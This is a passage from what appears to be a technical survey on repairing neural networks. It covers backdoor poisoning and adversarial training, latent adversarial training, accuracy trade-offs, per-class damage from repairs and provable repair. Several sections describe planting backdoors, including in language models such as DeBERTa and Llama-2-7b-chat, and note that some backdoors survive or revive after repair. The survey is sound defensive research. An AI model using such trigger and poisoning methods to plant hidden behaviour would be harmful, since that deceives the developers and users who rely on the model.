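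Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, got the opposite result on MNIST. They put a faint X in the top left corner of some digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave those digits the attacker's label. Poisoned digits made up 5% to 30% of the training set. After ordinary training, the backdoor always worked. After adversarial training with the same limit of 0.3, the backdoor worked 0% to 6% of the time, and error on clean test digits was 2% to 6%.

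With no poison, the adversarially trained network misclassified 2% of the training digits. Counting the attacker's labels as correct, its error rose to 7% with 5% poison, about 17% with 15%, and about 33% with 30%. The extra errors roughly match the number of poisoned digits, which suggests that the network failed to learn the attacker's labels. Manoj and Blum propose that developers inspect the data when they expect a low adversarial loss on the training set but cannot reach it.

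They also have a theory of why backdoors are possible. They define a model's memorization capacity as the number of extra groups of unusual inputs that it can label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. In their framework, a backdoor can succeed only if this capacity is at least one. If a linear classifier has d inputs but ordinary data varies in only s dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s. One such unused dimension is the corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger on MNIST. A classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on ordinary data, so an attacker can choose the weight. Adversarial training determines the right answers only in the part of this unused space that the permitted changes reach.

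### The trigger and the permitted changes

Gao and colleagues did the most to reconcile these results, by varying both the trigger and the kind of adversarial training. The table combines some of their CIFAR-10 results with the other two experiments. "Relabelled" means that the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned images:

| Experiment | Trigger | Changes used in training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
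|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint X, relabelled | L∞, 0.3 | 100% | 0–6% |
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | 3 × 3 sticker, true labels | L∞, 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 sticker, true labels | L∞, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 checkerboard, true labels | L∞, 12/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 checkerboard, true labels | Spatial, 0.025 | 100% | 3.0% |
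| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint cartoon over the whole image, relabelled | L∞, 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether the trigger lies in B, the set of changes that the network must withstand. Manoj and Blum's X lies in B. During training, any clean 3 may appear with a faint X and the label 3, so a rule that X means 0 causes errors throughout the data. A sticker that turns dark pixels white exceeds the L∞ limit and so lies outside B. The network can therefore learn the sticker rule without making any extra errors on perturbed clean images.

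The protection from L∞ training therefore depends on how much the trigger changes each pixel. Weng and colleagues' one-pixel trigger covers almost none of the image, but training with an L∞ limit of 8/255 offers no protection if that pixel changes completely. A faint cartoon over the whole image changes each pixel only a little, which is roughly what L∞ training prepares a network for.

Spatial training works differently against the checkerboard, because even small shifts in pixel positions distort a pattern of nine squares and leave the network no stable trigger to learn. These shifts do little to a cartoon spread over the whole image, and Gao and colleagues found spatial training a poor defence against that trigger. Every type of adversarial training they tried weakened a third trigger, WaNet's slight warping of the image.

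One result does not fit. With L∞ training, the checkerboard's success rate rose as the limit increased to 12/255, then fell to almost zero at 16/255, even though that limit is still far too small to include a checkerboard. Clean accuracy had fallen to about 70% by then, so perhaps the network was having trouble learning any fine detail.

Training on random distortions protected against a backdoor much less than training on adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues trained one network on each kind of spatial distortion, and both had about 84% clean accuracy. The checkerboard backdoor succeeded 45% of the time on the network trained with random distortions and 3% of the time on the other.

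A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined L∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 with spatial ones. Against seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this composite training reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a random pattern blended over the image still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Gao and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy, and 2/255 is a quarter of the limit that Weng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The composite network may therefore be much easier to fool with ordinary adversarial examples.

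The timing of the training also matters. In all three of these studies, the poisoned images stay in the training set with the attacker's intended labels, so every pass through the data reinforces the trigger. PUD starts with a trained network and removes most of the poisoned images before fine-tuning it; in one test, its filters caught at least 499 of 500. Niu and colleagues' success with repair is therefore compatible with Weng and colleagues' failure with training from scratch.

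Weng and colleagues found something similar when they repaired already trained networks with backdoors by reconstructing the trigger and training the network to ignore it. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the repair left attack success at 39.3% on a normally trained network but only 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The two networks also had different kinds of poison (relabelled and clean-label, respectively), so the training may not account for the whole difference. However, two filters for removing poison in advance caught between 82% and 100% of the relabelled poison with ordinary training but only about half of the clean-label poison with adversarial training. A method like PUD, which depends on filters, could therefore have trouble with a network adversarially trained on clean-label poison.

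### Triggers without poison, and poison without triggers

A network can have backdoor-like weaknesses even if its training data was not poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 networks that others had trained on clean data and found 315 fixed patterns or transformations that worked like triggers. One patch, covering 0.9% of the image, made a standard ImageNet classifier give the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 validation images. These "natural backdoors" fall between backdoors and adversarial perturbations, since nobody planted them but a single trigger works on many images.

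Tao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training against small perturbations does little to remove backdoors, because triggers can change an image much more than those perturbations do. Retraining the networks against the triggers they had found worked, and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Here too, the training has to include the kind of change the attacker will use.

An attacker can also poison the data to undermine adversarial training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features? (2022)* describes a "stability attack", which makes tiny changes to the training images that strengthen their easily erased patterns. A developer who then uses adversarial training as usual gets a network with poor robust accuracy. The attack uses no trigger, so a test for backdoors would find nothing. As a defence, the paper proposes training with a larger perturbation limit than the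 network will need in use.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) studied a theoretical question related to whether networks must choose between resisting backdoors and resisting adversarial examples. Some companies deliberately put a backdoor in their own network as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs. The paper proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that cannot be removed, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with given resources, using inputs that look like ordinary data. For some fairly simple tasks, the first two are possible together. Which of the three exist also depends on how much computing power each side has. The theorem gives no support to the idea that improving resistance to one attack must always weaken resistance to the other, though it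 does not predict how adversarial training will affect a given network.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

All of these methods need a set of permitted changes, and choosing it well requires some idea of the attack. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by perturbing the values inside the network instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a hidden layer. The first part, f, turns an input into a list of hidden values, and the second part, g, turns those values into an output. The objective becomes

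min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The only change from standard adversarial training is that δᵢ is now applied after f. Nobody expects a real attacker to change hidden values directly, but a trigger has to work by changing some of them. Those changes may be easier to find than the trigger, because a network uses far fewer concepts to classify images than there are possible images. The perturbation can also produce hidden values that no real input would, which may help to cover failures the developer has not thought of. To keep the values plausible, Casper and colleagues restrict each perturbed value to the range seen in the current batch.

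Of the three meanings of "one method", a shared defence comes closest to a procedure that can be used without knowing which failure is present. To test such a defence, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in a network by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it on clean data with standard adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or random perturbations of the hidden values. None of the three methods used the triggers. They repeated this with different limits ε and measured networks at several points in training, because a developer could choose any of these trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness.

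The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It had eight backdoors, four triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch and four by a natural feature that appears in some photographs. The tests also included 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training. In each comparison, latent training produced all of the best trade-offs: no network trained with another method matched or beat them on both measures.

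Casper and colleagues summarised the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by plotting one against the other and measuring the area under the curve through the best networks. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than standard adversarial training did for both the unseen attacks and the patch backdoors, but by only 1.5% more for the natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare areas, so they are little guide to how many more triggered images a network would classify correctly. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to perturb by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. This favours latent training, because standard adversarial training has no layer to choose.

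Standard adversarial training made most of the image networks more vulnerable to the unseen attacks. The training used L_p perturbations, like the L∞ training that failed against stickers, but the unseen attacks were of other kinds.

Results on text were less impressive. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to recognise passages in which somebody gets injured. They gave it eight backdoors, each a single mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data. For latent training, they perturbed the third of the model's 24 layers. Its advantage over adversarial training was 1.1% for unseen attacks written by people and 1.0% for the backdoors, and it did not always do better. It did best among the networks that balanced clean and robust performance fairly evenly.

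They also tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with seven billion parameters, forget undesirable text and backdoors that had been planted in the model. Across all three tasks, they conclude that latent training usually gives better robustness to new attacks and better clean performance than standard adversarial training. But in some configurations, both kinds of training made the chatbot's backdoor stronger when the training examples did not contain the trigger. Weng and colleagues had seen adversarial training help an attacker while the poison was still in the data, whereas the chatbot's backdoor grew stronger during later training on clean data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore cannot assume that extra adversarial training is harmless.

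Later research on language models has moved towards perturbations that target specific behaviours. Casper and colleagues designed their attacks only to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version from 2024, in which the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular harmful behaviour and training teaches the model to resist. The developer must decide in advance which behaviour to prevent, but doesn't need to know which prompt or trigger might cause it.

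## What repair costs in clean performance

In most of the experiments described so far, adversarial training made networks less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or a weakness of current methods. They may also be measuring it badly, because average clean accuracy can stay about the same while a repaired network becomes much worse at recognising one class.

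### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

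Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean differs by only 0.06 between the classes while its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

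An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects x₁, which is either 1 or −1. But the same attacker can move the average of the weak features from about 0.03 to about −0.03, its usual value for the other class. The classifier that uses this average is then right less than 1% of the time.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. Consider an input whose x₁ points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. In ordinary data, its label is almost certainly −1 and x₁ is wrong, as it is for 5% of inputs. Under attack, its label is almost certainly +1 and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so it must give the same answer in both. Such conflicts make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier that is 99% accurate there can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, about 95% of inputs are conflicts, and the classifier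 gets at most a fifth of these right, or 19% of all inputs.

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, while a classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both measures. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy with few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets.

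### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where its answer changes. If a network misclassifies 5% of ordinary images and another 30% lie within ε of the boundary, its robust error is the sum, 35%.

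In one example, every input is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

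Zhang and colleagues developed TRADES, one of the methods compared with PUD earlier, to let developers choose a balance between the two errors. For two classes, it minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max_{x'} φ(f(x)·f(x')/λ)

Here the sign of f(x) is the predicted class, y is the label (+1 or −1), x' is any permitted alteration of x, and φ is a loss that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards giving x and its worst alteration the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the strip example, a very small λ produces the classifier that always answers "positive", and a very large λ produces the perfect but fragile one.

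The division into two errors does not itself imply a conflict. Both could be zero if the classes were far enough apart.

### Are real images far enough apart?

To withstand attacks of size ε, a classifier needs images of different classes to be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise an attacker could turn two images with different labels into the same image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest such distances in four data sets, using the largest difference in any single input value:

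| Data set | Twice the usual attack size (2ε) | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet (some classes) | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.180 |

All the distances are more than 2ε, though Yang and colleagues left out a handful of bad examples, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels. MNIST images are far enough apart even for the larger ε of 0.3 in Weng's and Manoj's experiments.

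Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists when the classes are separated. It picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. An attack that moves the image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the answer stays correct. But the classes overlap or touch in the tasks that Tsipras and Zhang constructed.

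The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Computing its output would require the distance to every possible picture of a cat, including those nobody has taken. A new picture of a cat may be closer to some dog in a finite training set than to any of the cats, even if it is more than 2ε from all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite data sets do not guarantee perfect results on new images.

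They attribute the loss of clean accuracy seen in practice to training methods. The robust methods they tested, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' task does not produce proper adversarial examples. An input with shifted weak features, unlike a slightly altered digit, is more likely to belong to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. The paper accepts that other definitions of an adversarial example may lead to a different conclusion.

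### The measured gap

The theory therefore does not rule out an image classifier that is both accurate and robust, but nobody has yet trained one that comes close to the best ordinary networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It does not list ordinary networks for comparison, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added them for 186 of its models. The table gives the most robust network for each task and the average difference in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture:

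| Task and attack limit | Most robust network: clean, robust | Average difference in clean accuracy | Robust networks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60%, 75.28% | −7.92 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51%, 87.28% | −4.04 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13%, 44.78% | −13.96 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80%, 62.12% | −8.52 points | 30 |

When Bunzel had no ordinary network of the same architecture to compare against, he used a similar one, which widens the average gap on CIFAR-100 to 17.47 points. Some of that increase seems to come from a mistake, because the comparison figure for the top CIFAR-100 network works out at 95.34%. That is the accuracy Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

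The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. RobustBench had no networks published after 2024 when Bunzel made the comparison, so the figures may not reflect the latest methods.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends a good deal on the method. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy under the strongest known attack. (The network in the table above drops from 44.78% to 42.25% robust accuracy under a stronger attack and comes second.) MixedNUTS, in third place, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Compared with the top network, it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy,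 which supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the loss comes from current methods. However, it has to run two networks, and its clean accuracy is still below the 96.08% of the best ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier in Bunzel's comparison.

The repairs described earlier usually lose less clean accuracy. Typical losses range from under a point for SHARPEN against FGSM to about three points for NNrepair, with DefEnSyn and PUD mostly in between. However, these repairs were tested against weaker attacks than RobustBench uses.

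### How an average can hide damage to one class

All of these costs are averages over every class. Song and colleagues examined what backdoor repairs do to each class separately. If A_c(f) is the clean accuracy of network f on class c, the loss for that class is

D_c = max(0, A_c(before repair) − A_c(after repair))

D_c is zero for a class that improves. The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail loss is the average D_c over the 20% of classes that lose most, which is two classes in CIFAR-10 and 20 in CIFAR-100. The tail loss distinguishes a repair that damages one class from one that damages many.

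Suppose a network has 100 classes with equally many test images, and a repair lowers its accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged. Average accuracy falls by 50/100, or 0.5 points. If another class gains 50 points, the average doesn't change. The worst-class loss is 50 points in both cases.

Song and colleagues tested six repair methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German road signs. For each data set, they planted three kinds of backdoor: BadNets, which adds a white square to the image; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and Input-Aware, which uses a separate network to generate a different trigger for each image. Four of the six methods were plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, I-BAU and NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it to guide the repair of the original.

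The other two methods were:

- ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) looks for neurons that easily cause misclassification when their values are disturbed. It gives every neuron a score and removes those below a threshold, with no fine-tuning afterwards.
- D3 (distance-driven detoxification) fine-tunes the network while pushing its weights away from their backdoored values. In these experiments, it pushed only the weights of the final layer.

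Song and colleagues gave each method a trusted clean sample of 5% of the training set and repeated each repair three times with different samples. Most methods produce a series of candidate networks, for instance after different numbers of training epochs. From the candidates with an attack success rate of 10% or less, Song and colleagues picked the one with the highest average clean accuracy, and only then calculated the class losses. Researchers using the usual measures would have picked the same networks.

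These are some of the results, with accuracy changes and losses in percentage points:

| Data set and backdoor | Repair | Attack success after repair | Change in average accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
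| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| Road signs, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

ANP lowered average accuracy by 1.91 points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. That class accounts for about half a point of the average loss. D3 nearly eliminated its backdoor and slightly raised average accuracy, so it would easily pass the example repair test given earlier (at most 5% attack success and a two-point loss of accuracy). Yet its worst class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of the three runs.

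Some worst-class loss would appear by chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair changed ten answers in every class, and each change was equally likely to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, the worst of the 100 classes would typically lose about eight points. Fine-Pruning's loss of 9.67 points is not far above that, but losses of 25 or 52 points are much too large to explain this way.

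The losses also vary with the architecture. Against WaNet on CIFAR-100, ANP's tail loss was 2.63 points on one architecture and 15.42 on another. Against BadNets, D3 lowered average accuracy by 7.72 points on one architecture but raised it by 0.92 on another.

### Which classes lose accuracy

The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target. Neurons that help the backdoor produce the target label may also help the network recognise real members of that class, and ANP does no fine-tuning to compensate for removing them.

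But the target was usually not the class that lost the most accuracy. Song and colleagues report 48 combinations of data set, backdoor and repair method. In 36 of them, the target was not the worst-hit class in any run. In only five, all using ANP, was it the worst-hit class in every run. When D3 repaired the Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-100, the target lost one point while another class lost 25. With WaNet on road signs, none of the six methods lowered accuracy on the target, but each lowered it on some other class by 5 to 16 points.

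The methods also tend to harm different classes. For each pair of methods, Song and colleagues listed the fifth of classes that each method harmed most, then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22. For two lists of 20 classes, that would mean about seven in common, whereas two random lists of that length from CIFAR-100 would share about four. A developer therefore has to check every class after each repair, rather than only those that an earlier repair harmed.

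The clean sample may be one reason the losses are uneven. On CIFAR-100, it is 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images or about 25 per class, and Song and colleagues did not balance the classes when they drew it. A repair may do worst on classes with few or unusual examples in the sample.

### The defender's clean data

In that experiment, the clean images came from the same collection as the training data. A real defender may not have such images. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving repair methods the same number of clean images from different sources. They set aside some of the original images before training, changed the brightness of others, generated synthetic images, and took external images from ImageNet, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR-10's.

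The table shows the results for three methods against a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then attack success:

| Source of clean images | ANP | Fine-tuning | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside from the original data | 89.03%, 1.28% | 88.72%, 1.90% | 86.79%, 0.68% |
| Changed brightness | 86.91%, 0.28% | 88.23%, 1.57% | 87.58%, 1.73% |
| Synthetic | 88.44%, 0.46% | 86.19%, 3.23% | 88.50%, 0.42% |
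| External | 82.74%, 0.00% | 76.42%, 1.67% | 79.87%, 0.78% |

Fine-tuning on external images removed the backdoor as well as fine-tuning on images from the original data, but the resulting network was over 12 points less accurate. ANP lost about half as much accuracy, probably because it changes less of the network. Synthetic images preserved accuracy adequately on CIFAR-10 but very poorly on Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set. There, a method called FT-SAM reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 0.04%, but the repaired network classified only 15.39% of clean images correctly.

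Repairing the network with images it had already seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but was sometimes worse at removing the backdoor, for example when Wei and colleagues used fine-tuning against the Blend attack. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values, which D3 is also designed to do. Moving the weights further can make the network forget what it learned about ordinary images.

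Their remedy, Guided Input Calibration, slightly adjusts each clean image before the repair so that the backdoored network classifies it correctly with more confidence. This is the reverse of an adversarial attack. The adjusted images are meant to resemble the network's original training data. With external images, this raised clean accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06% and reduced attack success from 1.67% to 1.14%. With some other methods, attack success rose slightly but stayed below 2% in all the BadNets tests on CIFAR-10. The defender still needs labelled images that are reasonably similar to the original data.

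Many published repairs were tested with clean images from the original training set, so a defender who has to use other images may get lower accuracy than reported. The accuracy losses on individual classes that Song and colleagues report could also be larger with other images.

### Papers that report only average accuracy

Most of the repair results in earlier sections include only one figure for clean performance, an average across all classes. On CIFAR-10, a one-point loss in that average could mean a ten-point loss in one of the ten classes, or larger losses partly offset by gains in other classes. The average is even less informative when there are more classes. DefEnSyn's largest loss on ImageNet was 1.33 points, which could in principle mean that the network no longer recognised nearly 20 of its 1,000 classes, though nothing suggests that this happened.

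For a road-sign classifier, it matters a great deal whether the lost accuracy is spread over 43 signs or falls mainly on "stop". Researchers could report this with almost no extra work, since the test that gives average accuracy also gives the accuracy for each class. The definition of a successful repair could then limit the accuracy lost on the worst-affected class as well as the average loss.

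Song and colleagues measured class losses only in image classifiers repaired against backdoors. Average accuracy can hide class losses after any kind of repair, and Arachne's attempt to correct errors on cats at the expense of dogs shows that accuracy repairs can also move errors between classes. But the losses of 25 and 52 points come from particular backdoor repairs and don't show how unevenly a repair against adversarial examples would affect the classes.

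## Whether a repair survives new attacks, and what can be proved

NNrepair and SHARPEN were tested on adversarial examples generated before the repair, but an attacker can generate new ones against the repaired network.

### Old examples and new ones

A fixed attack set is a collection of adversarial examples that testers compute against the unrepaired network and reuse on the repaired one. In a fresh attack, they compute new examples against the repaired network.

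Usman and colleagues don't say which network supplied the gradients for their FGSM examples, but it was almost certainly the original, because the repair relied on training images attacked in the same way. Sun and colleagues are more explicit, defining the attack set as altered versions of images that the original network classifies correctly. They attacked the images at two strengths but don't say whether one version of an image could be used in the repair and the other in the test.

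Robust accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples can be misleading. Suppose each input is a single number, a classifier answers A below 0.5 and B above it, and an attacker may move an input by up to 0.05. Three inputs of class A lie at 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48. The attacker moves each to 0.501, and the classifier answers B for all three. The defender stores these examples and moves the boundary to 0.502. The classifier now gets all the stored examples right, so robust accuracy on the fixed set rises from 0% to 100%.

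A fresh attack only has to reach 0.503. The repair increases the changes it needs from 0.041, 0.031 and 0.021 to 0.043, 0.033 and 0.023, but these are all within the limit, so robust accuracy is still 0%.

FGSM takes a full step of ε instead of stopping at the decision boundary, so a repair usually has to move the boundary further to correct FGSM examples. But an image has hundreds or thousands of input values, and FGSM moves each one up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Changing some weights also changes the gradient, so a repair can block the old combination of changes while another of the same size still works.

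Guidotti (2021), in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, describes using a constraint solver to try to make MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers resist FGSM. The networks had too many parameters for the solver, so he and his colleagues kept the convolutional layers, replaced the later ones with a simpler model, and repaired that model's parameters. The repaired networks withstood the examples used in the repair and other examples generated before it, but not the attack in general. This repair would have counted as a success by the measure that the NNrepair and SHARPEN papers use.

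### Stronger attacks on repaired networks

The usual stronger test is AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. It attacks each network anew, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. One of them, Square, uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients, so AutoAttack can succeed even if a repair has made the gradients misleading.

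Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, ran AutoAttack on repaired CIFAR-10 networks. Their repairs were fine-tuning, which can change every weight, so the results may not carry over to methods that change only a few. They used 1,000 test images and an L∞ limit of 8/255. One version of the repair chose its training images by neuron coverage, a software-testing measure that favours sets of inputs that activate as many neurons as possible. These are the accuracies for a network that began with no defence:

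| Repair | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 86.5% | 68.9% | 85.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, images chosen by neuron coverage | 75.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 23.8% |

Both repairs have nearly 70% robust accuracy against FGSM, but against AutoAttack one has 36.6% and the other 23.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore overstate their robustness and hide most of the difference between them.

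After adversarial fine-tuning, PGD lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. This is odd, because PGD takes many steps and should do at least as much damage as FGSM, as it does on the unrepaired network. Ghamizi and colleagues don't explain the result, but the network had trained on PGD examples, so it may have learned to mislead that attack in particular.

For one network, making test examples from images that the repair had already used raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.4% to 62.7%.

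Another of their experiments bears on whether one network can be cured of everything. They took five networks that already had adversarial training and fine-tuned them for 40 more epochs on ordinary images, which is the obvious way to improve clean accuracy:

| Robust network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 87.0% → 93.5% | 49.3% → 30.7% |
| Carmon | 89.7% → 95.0% | 59.5% → 6.6% |
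| Rebuffi | 92.2% → 95.7% | 66.6% → 19.7% |
| Gowal28 | 87.5% → 91.6% | 63.4% → 53.4% |
| Gowal70 | 88.7% → 90.9% | 66.1% → 68.0% |

Clean accuracy rose in all five networks, but robust accuracy fell in four. A developer who repaired a network against adversarial examples and then repaired its accuracy could therefore lose most of the benefit of the first repair. This loss is not inevitable, since robust accuracy did not fall in the Gowal70 network, but the experiment does not explain why. One table in the paper gives the Carmon network's starting accuracy as 91.9%, while two others give 89.7%.

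A defence may have a weakness that AutoAttack and other standard attack packages don't exploit. Testers can look for such a weakness by designing an attack for that specific defence, such as the averaging attack suggested earlier against DefEnSyn's random programs.

### Backdoors that remain after a repair

Testing a repair on old images is less of a problem for backdoors. An attacker who trained a network to respond to a white square can't plant a different trigger once he no longer controls the network, so the original triggered images are a fair test of what he planted. However, a low attack success rate measures only how the network behaves at the time of the test.

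Song and colleagues cite two studies showing that a repair can pass the usual test, a low attack success rate, while leaving part of the backdoor in place. Min and colleagues found that networks that passed this test after repair could quickly recover the backdoor behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors could lie dormant in networks treated with existing defences and later become active again.

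This could happen if a repair only blocked the backdoor's effect late in the network, a possibility raised earlier for SHARPEN. The two studies do not imply that every repair leaves a dormant backdoor, and attack success rate cannot be used to tell which methods do. The near-zero rates that SHARPEN and PUD achieved are good evidence that those networks no longer responded to the trigger, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor had been permanently removed.

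### Proofs for listed inputs

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed, whereas a proof could rule out every attack of a stated kind. Several repair methods provide proofs, but how useful a proof is depends on which inputs it covers.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced PRDNN, which uses linear programming, a standard way of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. In its pointwise form, the user lists a finite number of inputs and the condition each output must meet. Linear programming is difficult to apply here because changing a weight in an early layer may switch later neurons on or off, and the output is then no longer a linear function of the change.

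PRDNN avoids this by keeping two sets of weights. The original weights determine which neurons are on for each input, and the repaired weights determine the values those neurons pass on. With the on/off pattern fixed, the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change that meets every condition or show that none exists. The repaired network is slightly slower and has an unusual structure.

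The proof covers only the listed inputs. NNrepair's solver gives a similar guarantee for a last-layer expert, but merging the experts can break it. PRDNN repairs all the listed inputs in a single network, so its guarantee applies to the final network.

### Proofs for regions

PRDNN can also handle infinitely many inputs if they form a region with straight edges and the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. After both repairs, the small network used to illustrate NNrepair put [0.6, 1] in class 1 but [0.61, 1] in class 0. Suppose the user wants every input on the line from [0, 1] to [0.7, 1] to be in class 1.

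No neuron switches on or off along this line. The difference between the two outputs therefore changes at a constant rate, and if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. Let δ be the change to the weight from N3 to y1, measured from its original value of 1.5. Then

y1 − y0 = 4·N2 + (δ − 0.5)·N3

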